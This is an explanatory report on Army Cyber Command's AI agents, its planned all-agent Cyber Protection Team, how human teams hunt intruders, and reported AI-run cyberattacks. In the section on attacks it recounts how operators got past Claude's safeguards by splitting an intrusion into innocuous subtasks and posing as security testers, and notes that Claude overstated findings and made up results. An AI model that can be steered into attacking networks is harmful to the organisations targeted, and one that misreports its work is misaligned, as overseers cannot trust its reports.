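# Army Cyber Command's AI agents and its plan for an all-agent Cyber Protection Team

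## What did Army Cyber Command announce in October 2026?

US Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER) is the Army headquarters that operates, secures and defends the Army's computer networks and attacks the networks of adversaries. On 12 October 2026 its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said that the command was giving more of this work to AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model works towards a goal over many steps, using software tools and reacting to the results. He also said that Task Force Lexington, a small group inside the command, had "mapped out" a Cyber Protection Team made up entirely of agents. Such a team traditionally has about 39 people, who hunt for intruders on friendly networks and help remove them.

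At the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army (AUSA) in Washington, Eubank described agents at various points between training and real work, and a design for an all-agent team. Nobody reported then that such a team was in service.

### The remarks of 12 October

*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026), on the defence news site DefenseScoop, gives the fullest account. Agents now have more work roles, which are defined jobs in the cyber force, each with its own training standard. The task force started with a few, such as exploitation analyst and data engineer, and has since added others, including analytic support and network analyst. Agents also work inside the Army's portion of the Department of Defense Information Network (DODIN), which comprises all the US military's networks.

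In the sentence about the all-agent team, only the words "mapped out" are Eubank's own, and the rest is paraphrase. The phrase could mean that the task force has listed the jobs in a human team and matched an agent to each, or that working agents already exist for all of them. Eubank's next words suggest more than a list. He said the task force "has built those out" and has been "training them, and then having them do operations inside of a sandbox", an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's mistakes away from real systems. People oversee what the agents do, retrain them and, "over time", have let them work inside the Army's network.

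The task force therefore builds an agent for a role, trains it, runs it in the sandbox and finally lets it onto the live network. Eubank did not say how many of the roles in the mapped-out team had reached that last stage. The phrase "over time" gives no date, and it may refer to individual agents rather than the team, because ARCYBER already had some agents on live networks in the summer. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, Eubank said in August that 17 "agentic mission elements and cyber protection mission elements" searched the DODIN every day. A mission element is a part of a team that can carry out a mission on its own.

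The total may be larger than 17. *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, an account of the same August panel by its organiser, AFCEA, describes 17 agentic mission elements "along with" the protection-team elements. On either reading, the elements are parts of teams. Neither account gives the number of agents in each element or the number of people working beside them.

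A second press account of Eubank's remarks at AUSA, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026), doesn't mention the all-agent team. It focuses on supervision and quotes Eubank as saying that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop". "Human-in-the-loop" usually means that a person must approve an action before the system takes it. Eubank also said that an agent could complete in two days work that took an analytics support officer six months. The report doesn't identify the task or mention any check on the quality of the result, so the figure is weak evidence of how well agents do the job.

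The claim about a complete agent team thus rests on one reporter's account of what Eubank said. An Army photo caption identifies the session as Warriors Corner #3, but the Army does not appear to have published a transcript or recording that would settle what "mapped out" meant.

Eubank said none of the command's agents "have strayed to this point", and he credited a "tight framework" for using them. That is the command's own assessment, and he did not say what would count as straying. He described the agents as "basic" and "only allowed to do so much", just as a human operator's permissions are narrow. The guardrails, or limits on what an agent may access or do, draw on what human operators have learned over the years. Eubank expects the guardrails to loosen. He said the command opens up the framework as the agents learn, and one question it is asking is how to "incrementally reduce the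 guardrails over time".

### The command and its networks

ARCYBER dates from 2010 and has its headquarters at Fort Gordon, Georgia. U.S. Cyber Command's *CYBER 101* (2022) listed more than 16,500 soldiers, civilian employees and contractors at ARCYBER. Its units then included the Army Network Enterprise Technology Command, the 780th Military Intelligence Brigade and the Army Cyber Protection Brigade. By comparison, Task Force Lexington had about ten people, a mix of civilians and service members, according to Eubank's descriptions in August.

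ARCYBER is also the Army's component of US Cyber Command, the joint headquarters responsible for American military operations in cyberspace. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing paper for members of Congress, lists four components that provide forces to the joint command, one each from the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force. One of US Cyber Command's two subordinate commands, the DOD Cyber Defense Command, grew out of the headquarters that oversaw the daily running and defence of the DODIN. Eubank said in October that Task Force Lexington was sharing its tools with that command, so software that began on the Army's part of the network could come to be used on other parts.

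The DODIN is larger and more mixed than its name suggests. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), an earlier paper on cyberspace operations, describes a global infrastructure that carries defence, national security and related intelligence information. Some officials now call it the Department of War Information Network. The same primer divides military work in cyberspace into these categories:

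- DODIN operations design, build, configure, secure, operate and maintain the military's own systems and networks.
- Defensive cyberspace operations protect the department's networks or other friendly ones. They include active as well as passive measures, and they can take place outside the DODIN.
- Offensive cyberspace operations project power by applying force in and through cyberspace. The military authorises them in the same way as operations in the physical world.

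Eubank describes his command's job as to "operate, secure, defend and attack." The first two correspond to DODIN operations, "defend" to defensive operations and "attack" to offensive ones. ARCYBER's official task list from 2022 differs slightly because it groups building networks with operating them and includes influence operations, which Eubank leaves out.

A Cyber Protection Team is defensive, and so is the all-agent version. But Ceder reported Eubank as saying that ARCYBER uses AI for all four tasks, including attack. The agents that had taken on "red team" roles by August also serve a defensive purpose, since a red team plays the attacker to test its own side's defences.

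### What an agent consists of

The kind of AI model used in these agents takes in text and produces text. To act on a network, the model needs a harness, the surrounding software that makes it an agent by giving it tools, memory, instructions and limits.

Suppose the job is to find out whether somebody has broken into a server. The harness gives the model an instruction and a list of available tools, perhaps one that searches login records and another that searches running programs. The model outputs a request for one search. If the limits permit it, the harness runs the search and returns the results to the model as new text. The model might next output a narrower search, a request to look at a second machine or a written finding. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops it. The harness also keeps notes from earlier steps, because the model has no record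 of them beyond the text it is given.

Much of what an agent can do therefore depends on parts other than the model. However capable its model is, an agent can disconnect a computer only if its harness gives it a tool for doing so. Eubank has not described ARCYBER's guardrails in technical terms, but restrictions on access would normally sit in the harness and in the permissions of the accounts the agent uses. AFCEA quoted him as saying that Task Force Lexington's job is "developing the agent, developing the harnesses and training the agents".

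### From the task force to the latest news

Eubank took command of ARCYBER on 3 December 2025, according to *Chief of Staff of the Army promotes new commander as Barrett retires* (Roman, 2025). The task force followed about four months later.

- April 2026: ARCYBER set up Task Force Lexington. Members of the command had come back from a visit to the West Coast convinced that a small group should work on AI and do nothing else. By Eubank's account, the group needed about 45 days to create and train agents that mimicked human workflows.
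- 27 April 2026: The Army brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for a tabletop exercise, a rehearsal by discussion, on AI in cyber defence. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) is the official account. In Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026), published three days later, Eubank said that what the command had expected in 12 to 18 months "has arrived today".
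- August 2026: The Army asked companies for proposals under Project Griffin, a pilot to buy agents that detect attacks on its networks and respond to them.
- 19 August 2026: Eubank revealed the existence of Task Force Lexington at TechNet Augusta, a military technology conference in Georgia.
- 12 October 2026: Eubank spoke at AUSA about the new work roles and the all-agent team.
- 19 October 2026: Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, reported on documents about a plan for autonomous agents that would hack adversaries. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, reported that the Army had chosen a bid for the programme.
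- Late October 2026: The Army named Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology as the companies for Project Griffin, with a combined value of $2.6 million, as Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*, reported on 28 October.

The Griffin announcement came later than planned. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber advisor to the secretary of the Army, had said at AUSA that the names would follow that week. Eubank said that another group within the command, Task Force Secure, would run the project, and the award does not concern the all-agent team. Pugh's statement on the award uses the term "SI", for super intelligence, which Harper describes as the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, but the products are the same sort of agents as before.

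There seems to have been no further public news about the all-agent team since 12 October. In early December, the AUSA article was still the newest story in DefenseScoop's *Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank* collection.

### What the command has not disclosed

ARCYBER has not named the models inside its agents. Eubank said in August that the command had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, the most capable systems that the leading AI companies sell. One reason was the price of tokens, the small units of text by which those companies charge. Another was to show that the command could do the work without the larger firms. His remarks do not establish how capable the task force's models are. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), the chief AI officer of US Cyber Command, the joint headquarters, described a plan to test and deploy the strongest models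 available and to build systems that can switch between models whatever their vendor or country of origin. It is not publicly known whether ARCYBER's agents run on those systems.

The number of agents is also unknown. The closest figure is the 17 mission elements, but each might hold one agent or a dozen. Eubank didn't say how many agents the planned team would have. A human team has about 39 posts, but the planned team might not have 39 agents, since one agent could do several jobs or many copies could share one.

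The command has not released error rates either. Eubank acknowledged in August that agents make mistakes and go back for retraining, but did not say how often. At least two rates matter for a team that hunts intruders: the share of real intrusions it misses and the share of its alarms that are false. Neither is available for the agents or for human teams doing the same work. The command has obvious reasons to keep quiet about the software that guards its networks, and perhaps about its misses, but outsiders therefore cannot check the claims about speed or good behaviour against any published record.

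Eubank did not set a date at AUSA for putting an all-agent team into service, and he did not describe a test that the team would have to pass first.

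## What does a human Cyber Protection Team do?

A Cyber Protection Team (CPT) hunts intruders who have got past a network's ordinary defences and are trying to stay hidden. The team goes to a network that somebody else runs and works there for a limited time.

The network's own administrators are on call around the clock, and their security work focuses on vulnerabilities, the weaknesses that an attacker could use. A CPT focuses instead on the attacker. In October 2017 Maj. Josh Rykowski, a mission team leader in the Army's Cyber Protection Brigade, told reporters that "we show up for a short duration with a threat focus". Lt. Gen. Paul Nakasone, who then commanded ARCYBER, said the teams were looking for "someone that does not want to be found in our network". The defence technology news site C4ISRNET reported both remarks in *A peek inside Army cyber protection teams*.

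The team still has to ask the network's administrators what normal activity looks like, because it arrives without knowing. It also has little power to change the network. A participant in a military exercise told C4ISRNET that a network's owner would not hand over "the keys to the kingdom", and that any changes the team recommended had to go through the local defenders.

A CPT has four functions. Wleklinski, Logan and colleagues, in *Optimizing Cyber Protection Team (CPT) Operations*, a 2025 study from the Naval Postgraduate School, take them from US Cyber Command's doctrine:

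- Hunting is the search for malicious activity that the network's existing alarms have missed, and the investigation of whatever turns up.
- Clearing removes the intruder from the affected parts of the network.
- Enabling hardening means recommending changes that make the network more difficult to break into, such as stricter firewall rules. The word "enabling" fits because the owner usually has to approve and make the changes.
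- Assessing means judging the state of the network's security, including whether the clearing and hardening worked. One way is to repeat the intruder's actions and see whether they still succeed.

### Size and structure

The Army team that Rykowski described had 39 people in four sections. A headquarters section ran the team and did some of the planning, and the other three were two mission elements and a support element. Rykowski said the elements had the same personnel and equipment, so the Army could swap them or send them on separate missions. They brought their own kit of servers, software and sensors, with defences to stop an infected network from infecting it.

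Teams used to consist of five specialised squads: mission protection, cyber threat emulation (imitating an attacker), counter-infiltration, cyber support and cyber readiness. In November 2020 C4ISRNET reported that an Air Force squadron was replacing them with smaller elements. Officials thought local IT staff could do many of the squads' jobs better, which would leave the teams more time to hunt. A small standard package was also quicker to send out than a group picked from a larger team. The Air Force version split the team into host and network elements, whereas Rykowski's Army elements were interchangeable.

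The change took years. *169th Cyber Protection Team is capable and ready* (McClanahan, 2019) reports that a full-time Maryland National Guard team of 38 still had support and readiness squads two years after Rykowski spoke. According to C4ISRNET, military schools also kept teaching the old model because it was still official doctrine, and new arrivals then learned a different method in their units. The same article, written some time after mid-2018, quotes Maj. Gen. Dennis Crall, a senior Pentagon cyber adviser, saying the department had "for the first time defined what a cyber protection team is", including its work roles. The job definitions that Task Force Lexington is now matching with agents are therefore fairly new.

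Recent documents suggest that CPTs are still organized into elements. An Army vacancy notice from July 2026 places a data engineer in a CPT "Support Element", and Eubank called his agents "mission elements" in August.

The Army doesn't seem to have published a recent count of its Cyber Protection Teams. The Cyber Protection Brigade's commander oversaw 20 in about 2018, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's BCT cyber teams to double in size*. An older plan described by AFCEA called for 40 teams, with 20 on active duty and ten each in the National Guard and the Army Reserve. A 2025 vacancy notice from U.S. Army Cyber Command put the brigade at more than 1,300 soldiers and civilians. The Reserve's cyber force gained a battalion in April 2026, according to *New cyber battalion bolsters Army Reserve's digital defense* (Thomas, 2026).

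### The main work roles

Civilians do some of the same jobs as soldiers. In July 2026 the Army was advertising civilian posts for network analysts, host analysts and data engineers on USAJOBS, the federal government's recruitment site. In *Analytic Support Officers*, Szewczyk and Ehrnstein (2025), both captains in the brigade, describe a military role there. U.S. Army Cyber Command's *Information Technology Cybersecurity Specialist (Policy and Planning)*, a notice for a post at the brigade, describes the planner's work.

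| Work role | Receives | Produces | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host analyst | Data from individual computers and servers, and from intrusion detection systems | Findings about intruders on those machines; advice on clearing and hardening | USAJOBS |
| Network analyst | The owner's network diagrams, scan results, sensor data and traffic | Network maps for the team; a baseline of normal traffic; tests of whether repairs worked | USAJOBS |
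| Analytic support officer | Very large sets of network traffic and computer logs | Statistical models, automated searches and charts that expose unusual activity | Szewczyk and Ehrnstein |
| Data engineer | Streams of raw data from many sources | Databases in a consistent format; network models for the hunt; advice to mission commanders | USAJOBS |
| Planner | The commander's objectives and guidance | Operations plans and orders | U.S. Army Cyber Command; Wleklinski and colleagues |

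A host is a single machine. The host analyst can see which programs ran on it, while the network analyst sees what passed between machines. A team needs both views. If an intruder encrypts the traffic, a network sensor can't read it, but the machine that sent it may have a record of the program responsible. An intruder who controls a machine can also tamper with its records, but a connection that appears in the records of only one of the two machines involved may reveal the intruder.

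At AUSA, Eubank compared the speed of analytic support officers with an agent's. Szewczyk and Ehrnstein are promoting the role, so their praise of it should be discounted somewhat, but their description shows that the work ranges from forming and testing hypotheses to building custom machine-learning models.

The clearest public account of who directs the analysts is Air Combat Command's *Cyber Vulnerability Assessment/Hunter (CVA/H)* (2024), a manual that binds Air Force teams but takes its terms from the joint doctrine. A mission element lead writes the overall plan and each day's plan, and deals with superiors. Under the mission element lead, a crew lead manages the analysts directly. Host or network analysts fill both positions, which are not separate work roles. All-source analysts request intelligence about the adversary and report the team's discoveries to the intelligence agencies.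 Air Force crews normally work no more than 12 hours at a time, after ten hours off duty.

### From the trigger to the assessment

The joint doctrine for these teams is US Cyber Command's Cyber Warfare Publication 3-33.4. Wleklinski and colleagues describe its operations process in six steps:

1. Objectives, effects and guidance. Threat intelligence, a campaign plan or the detection of malicious activity triggers a mission. Planners at the headquarters that controls the team decide which of the four functions the mission needs, and begin to set out its objectives.
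2. Terrain identification and prioritisation. "Terrain" here means the machines, connections and data on which the mission will take place. The planners define the mission's scope and find out which parts of the network matter most. This involves a site survey, a map of the network and an analysis of the adversary.
3. Capability analysis and force allocation. The team drafts a tactical plan and agrees its scope with the staff of the commander it is going to help. The planners can then allocate people and equipment.
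4. Orders production and dissemination. The headquarters turns this work into formal orders and publishes them.
5. Tactical planning and mission execution. The team makes its own detailed plan, gains access to the network and carries out the mission.
6. Assessment. The headquarters planners compare the results with the objectives and recommend improvements for later missions.

The hunt doesn't begin until step five. To find out how long the whole process takes, Wleklinski and colleagues listed the 126 tasks that the publication states or implies. They then listed the 23 documents and other products that the steps require, and judged eight of them essential. For each product, they recorded which organisation was accountable and which had to help, choosing from the team, the operations section of its controlling headquarters, the network's owner or supported command, and the intelligence agencies.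 Finally, they put the tasks on a Gantt chart, a timeline that shows which tasks have to wait for others.

The chart gave a best case of 28 days from the trigger to the end of the mission. That estimate allowed one or two days for each task and assumed that everybody was available, that the organisations never held one another up and that nobody had to redo anything. The paper argues that a real mission would take considerably longer, and that even 28 days is too slow against present-day intruders.

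The figure comes from those assumptions, since the study did not time any missions. The study also describes 126 tasks that have to follow one another, which would take 126 days at one day each. The total can be 28 only if many of them overlap, and the chart does let some tasks start or finish together, so on the study's own timeline the process must be less rigid than described. The study analyses the January 2020 publication and does not discuss whether the May 2022 update, which Air Combat Command cites, changed the process.

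Still, the study makes it plausible that coordination takes up much of the time. The Maryland team could assemble within four hours, according to McClanahan. U.S. Cyber Command reported that a joint hunt on Defense Department systems in Hawaii ran from 4 to 12 August 2023, though those dates probably leave out most of the planning. If the delay comes mainly from agreeing on the scope, issuing orders and getting access, faster analysts won't remove it.

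The paper proposes two remedies. One is to concentrate on the eight essential deliverables. The other is agile project management, in which a team works in short cycles and changes the plan as it learns, instead of finishing each stage before starting the next. The paper tests neither, and suggests that later researchers compare redesigned processes with records of past missions. That comparison would also need to check for errors, because some of the paperwork governs what outsiders may do on somebody else's network.

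### A hunt on a logistics network

Suppose that an Army division has a network for ordering parts and scheduling shipments, and intelligence warns that a hostile group is breaking into military supply systems. Cyber Protection Teams train to defend against this sort of threat. *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training* (Hull, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the 179th practised defending the systems behind deployment and sustainment, with some help from AI.

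The hunting method in this example comes from *TTP-Based Hunting* (Daszczyszak, Ellis and colleagues, 2019), a report that US Cyber Command sponsored at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The Army has its own manual, *Hunt Operations*, but Soldier Systems, a military equipment site, notes that the manual is a guide rather than a set of rules, so real teams may work differently.

The division's G6, the staff section responsible for its networks, asks for a team. *Integrating Cyber Protection Teams Into Training Exercises* (Erickson, 2025) describes an Army Reserve exercise that began in the same way. The exercise's G6 ordered CPT 183 to find out which vulnerabilities an attacker had exploited and to recommend how to prevent another attack. In the logistics case, a planner turns the request into objectives, then into an order that sets out where the team may look and what it may do.

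A mission element now studies the network. The network analyst scans it to check whether the administrators' diagrams are still accurate and draws a new map. With the administrators' help, the team marks the shipment database as the system whose loss would harm the division most. It also marks the domain controllers, the servers that check who may log in, because an intruder would probably have to go through them. An all-source analyst reports that the hostile group tends to copy a program from one Windows machine to another and schedule it to run later.

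The team can form a hypothesis from that habit. If the group is here, some machine should have run a scheduled task that started a file recently copied from another machine. Daszczyszak and colleagues, who use this example, prefer to hunt for behaviour because it is harder for an attacker to change than internet addresses or file names. An attacker needs some way of moving between machines and running programs, and Windows offers a limited number of ways. They also warn against searching for whatever is statistically unusual, because users and administrators do so many odd but harmless things that this method has tended to produce many false alarms.

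To test the hypothesis, the team needs records of files copied between machines, and the file, time and user for every scheduled task. The data engineer combines these records in one database, counts them by machine and finds that one depot has sent nothing for weeks. The host analyst asks the administrators to switch on the logging built into Windows, which is usually easier than installing a new sensor. The mission element lead has to weigh this request, since an intruder may notice the change and new monitoring can disrupt the depot's work. The new logs also won't cover earlier activity, and because most traces of an intrusion are short-lived, a team that wasn't collecting them at the time can rarely recover them.

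The first search returns, say, 400 matches. The administrators recognise nearly all of them as their own software updates, which they distribute in this way. The analytic support officer works out which accounts and machines normally take part in the updates and adjusts the search to leave them out. The officer has to do this carefully, because an intruder could use an administrator's account to avoid detection. In each of the three remaining matches, a clerk's account scheduled a program in the middle of the night on a machine that the clerk never uses.

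The host analyst examines the three machines to see what started the program and what the program did next. The network analyst traces their connections and finds a fourth machine, at the depot that had sent no records. The two analysts link each event to the one that caused it and work back to the clerk's computer, where a malicious email attachment had let the intruder in. They also find that the intruder reached the shipment database but, as far as the surviving records show, did not alter it.

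Now the team has to clear the network without stopping the division's supplies. It recommends disconnecting the four machines and the clerk's computer at the same time, so that the intruder can't move from one to another, and resetting the accounts involved. The mission element lead takes the recommendation to the network's owner, who may want to wait until an urgent shipment has gone out. Once the owner agrees, the local administrators make most of the changes. Under Air Combat Command's rules, an Air Force team doing this job could act on the network only within a set period, and would have to ask for more time if it needed it.

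To harden the network, the analysts advise the owner to limit who can schedule tasks on other people's machines and to block file sharing between computers that don't need it. The network analyst then repeats the intruder's steps. Copying a file to a test machine fails, as it should, but the analyst can still schedule a task from one forgotten service account. The administrators close that gap, and the analyst tries again.

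At the end, the team briefs the G6 on what it found, what the owner has changed and what remains to be done. The briefing should include the weeks for which the depot had no records, because the search would not have found any second intruder active there during that time.

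## Why does the Army want AI agents on its networks?

Army officials have made their case for agents in scattered remarks, but together the remarks form an argument with three premises:

- Speed: attackers use AI to work faster than human defenders can respond.
- Data: the Army's sensors collect more than its analysts can read.
- People: trained staff are too scarce to make up the difference.

Eubank has said that network defence "is moving at machine speed". Southwest Ledger's *Army leaders discuss human-machine teams, artificial intelligence-enabled agents* also reports his view that the Army cannot rely on people alone to find and respond to every vulnerability in time.

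Even if all three premises are true, they show only that the Army needs faster analysis that takes less of its people's time. Conventional automation might provide some of that, and agents might do the work badly. The public evidence for the premises is also uneven. It is strongest on speed, but mostly because of cases that became public after the Army had committed to agents.

### Attacks at machine speed

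In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected what it believes was the first large cyberattack to run mostly without people. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into "a handful" of them.

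The attackers had built their own harness around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A person entered a target, and the harness divided the attack into small tasks, such as scanning servers or testing passwords, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for a weakness and wrote code to exploit it. It then presented its findings and waited for a person to decide whether to go ahead. People also approved the use of stolen passwords to reach further machines and made the final decision about which data to take.

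Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to get from the first scan to a foothold inside the network, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. At its peak the operation sent several requests per second. By comparison, Wleklinski and colleagues put the best case for a Cyber Protection Team's mission at 28 days. A network's own administrators should respond long before a visiting team arrives, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but an attacker who can get inside in a few hours can do a lot of damage before the team's planners have finished their orders.

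The attack went less smoothly than those figures suggest. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and "discoveries" that were public information, so the operators had to check its results. Outsiders can't check much of Anthropic's account. The company names no victims, publishes no technical traces that other defenders could search for, and explains only in general terms how it estimated the AI's share of the work. It also sells AI to defenders and recommends in the same document that they use AI. MITRE has since added the campaign to its public catalogue of attacks, but the entry closely follows Anthropic's account and is not a second investigation.

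Better evidence came in autumn 2026. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) summarises a case from Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) in which no step needed human approval. Google's analysts call the attackers' system "exploit_agent". Its agents compare the code of widely used software before and after a patch, because the change shows where the flaw was. The system then writes and runs an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Any target that is slow to install the patch is at risk. The analysts had the operation's code and a server holding victims' data, which pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. They are less sure who was behind the attack, and the description "Russian-speaking" is based on comments in the code.

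The exploit_agent case also shows that speed has drawbacks for attackers. Google's analysts found that such tools leave conspicuous traces, which ought to help anyone hunting for them. And after the publishers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most of them didn't work.

Governments have confirmed other cases. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that the Swiss cybersecurity agency knew of five attacks using AI agents by late November, four of which succeeded. Three targeted critical infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded but caused no major disruption. Italy's incident response team saw agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours. The Swiss agency has not named the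 victims and doesn't know who the attackers were, but neither it nor the Italian team has an AI model to sell.

In most reported AI-assisted attacks, though, the AI only assisted a person. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database of published reports, puts 197 of its 289 attacks from January 2023 to mid-November 2026 in this group. It grades another 67 as semi-autonomous and 25 as attacks that the AI ran on its own. The trend favours Eubank's view, since AI did some of the attacking in 13 of the 80 attacks from 2025 and in 79 of the 177 from 2026. However, the database includes only attacks that someone noticed and wrote up, and only 57 of the 289 entries draw on two or more independent publishers.

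Attacks have become faster, but whether agents are the right answer depends partly on how the attackers get in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It also said that none of the weaknesses involved was new, and that the tools gave attackers no capability they would otherwise have lacked (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). According to The Hacker News, the weaknesses included missing authentication and passwords that programmers had left in shared code. An organisation can fix those without an agent, and the fixes work regardless of how fast an attacker moves.

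Eubank would presumably reply, as he did in April, that telling people to "patch faster" is unrealistic. The exploit_agent case supports him. If attackers can learn from a patch where to strike, the time for installing it shrinks to days or less, and an organisation the size of the Army will always patch some machines late. Google also counted 22 zero-days in use in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. A zero-day is a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so there is no patch to install. The count covers all attackers, whether or not they used AI.

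NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers, a difference that the phrase "machine speed" obscures. One likely reason is that mistakes do more harm in defense. The group that Anthropic caught failed against most of its targets and lost little by it, but a defensive agent that disconnects the wrong server disrupts the network it is supposed to protect.

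None of these cases involved a US military network, and the Army has not published comparable figures for attacks on its own networks. Some wartime evidence comes from Ukraine. The U.S. Army article *Army's principal cyber advisor says cyber key to preparing for future fight* quotes a panellist who said Russia had recently begun using AI to scan Ukrainian networks for vulnerabilities. Scanning is a much more modest use of AI than running a whole attack.

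### The tabletop exercise of April 2026

The Army's best-known discussion of the problem, AI Table Top Exercise 2.0, started from the attackers' speed. The half-day event took place at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an independent organisation, designed it and helped to moderate it. In the scenario, it is 2027 and a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has turned into a cyber war against American military networks. The adversary uses AI to launch what Brandon Pugh called "salvo after salvo" of attacks, which keep adapting to the Army's defences.

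Axios named 12 of the 14 companies that took part: Amazon Web Services, Booz Allen Hamilton, CrowdStrike, Darktrace, Google, Mattermost Federal, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, Veria Labs and Wiz. The other two asked for anonymity. About 15 chief executives attended an earlier exercise, in September 2025, which covered AI in the Army more generally.

Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes a seminar in which each executive suggested how to handle the crisis and then took questions from officers and officials. Participants did not play out the war move by move. The organisers had asked how to develop agents that improve the Army's defences and how to cope with a mix of old and new systems that the Army has modernised at different rates. The group also discussed ways to lure and mislead an enemy's agents, and which defensive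 processes the Army could eventually automate completely.

Eubank left with a list of 19 things to think about, none of which was a product. The main one was how much risk to accept from agents, and he told his staff to develop a "risk acceptance continuum" under which agents might get more freedom in wartime. Pugh said the Army was already "fantastic" at using AI to detect attacks and now needed agents that could respond to them, which is also the aim of Project Griffin. The Army planned to try some existing industry tools with two cyber defence units. According to its own account, such pilots could take place within 30 to 90 days.

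A discussion like this is a good way to expose decisions that nobody has made. If an executive proposes that an agent cut off an infected base, and no officer in the room knows who could authorise that, the Army has learned something useful without running any software. Eubank's list emphasises people and organisation, which suggests that the exercise worked this way.

The exercise is very weak evidence that the Army needs agents. Its designers gave the scenario an enemy that outpaces human defenders, so the exercise could not test whether real enemies do. The Army also asked participants to identify existing AI-driven tools that would help, which left little room for an answer without AI. Many of the participants sell such tools. Booz Allen Hamilton had already built one for ARCYBER, and Amazon Web Services later became one of the two companies in Project Griffin. Their experience is a good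 reason to invite them, but the Army can't learn from a seminar how often their products miss an intruder or raise a false alarm.

### More data than analysts can read

ARCYBER worried about the volume of data well before it had agents. In May 2023, Lt. Gen. Maria Barrett, Eubank's predecessor, said that anything AI could do to "buy down that complexity" in the Army's networks would be "absolutely fantastic", according to C4ISRNET's *US cyber leaders look to AI to augment network activities*.

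Her guidance that year led to a tool called Panoptic Junction. A group of specialists from across the Army looked for tedious work that people found hard to get right, and chose continuous monitoring of computer systems. Booz Allen Hamilton built the prototype from AI products already on the market. DefenseScoop's *DOD using Army tool to fulfill directive under AI executive order* explains how it works. One set of AI functions reads the Pentagon's authorisation records for an IT system, which show how the system is put together, and compares them with current threat intelligence to work out which risks matter most for that system. A second set then searches the system's event logs for signs of those risks.

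The method is meant to catch "living off the land", in which an intruder uses the legitimate tools already on a machine instead of bringing in malicious software. This technique is hard to spot because each action looks like ordinary administration, as in the example of the clerk's account and the scheduled tasks. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had got into American critical infrastructure, relied on it, and one of the two main test scenarios in 2024 imitated the group's behaviour.

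FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) reports that the prototype detected 87 per cent of malicious activity. This figure does not measure false alarms, and it is almost impossible to interpret without knowing how common they were. Suppose a network produces a million log events a day, 100 of them from an intruder. A tool with an 87 per cent detection rate flags 87 of the 100. If it also flags 1 per cent of the harmless events, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real and the tool would overwhelm the analysts it was supposed to help. If it flags only 0.01 per cent of the harmless events, it raises about 100 false alarms, so nearly half of all the alarms are real and the tool might be excellent.

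The command evidently knew about the problem. In DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot*, Barrett listed "false positive reduction" among the aims of the pilot that followed. She also said that the attacks the tool missed either had failed or could count as benign. That may be true, but the command made this judgement after running the test itself, and a defender would still want to know about a failed attack. These accounts also don't give the number of attacks in the test or show how human analysts would have done on the same data.

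Two newer tools deal with the volume of data more directly. The Army stores much of its security data on a platform called Gabriel Nimbus. Capt. Ryan Brown, who leads integration for ARCYBER's data managers, told the U.S. Army's news service in 2026 that the difficulty was making sense of so much data quickly enough for it to be useful. NimbusAI, which the Army calls an "intelligent workflow engine", and GuardianGPT, a chat interface, let an operator ask questions about the data in ordinary English and get a briefing back, instead of writing a database query and interpreting the results. Brown said this lets one analyst do the work of many.

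That is probably the best public statement of the data premise, and it contains no numbers. The Army's article mentions petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), but not how much of the data goes unread or how many intrusions analysts have missed as a result. The premise is still plausible, because no team could read every event from a network this large. Analysts have always relied on searches and filters, and the published results for Panoptic Junction don't show whether AI picks out the right events better than those methods do.

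### From advice to action

Panoptic Junction, NimbusAI and GuardianGPT help people find things, while other tools from the same period gave advice. In August 2025 ARCYBER had about a dozen AI projects, including GHOSTCREW, which was for red teams. Peraton's *Red Team Deployed* (2025), the contractor's announcement, describes software that monitors an operator's actions and suggests which tool to use next, how to use it and what strategy to follow. The operator makes the final decision. Peraton had just won the contract and was describing what it had proposed, so the faster training it promised had not yet been demonstrated.

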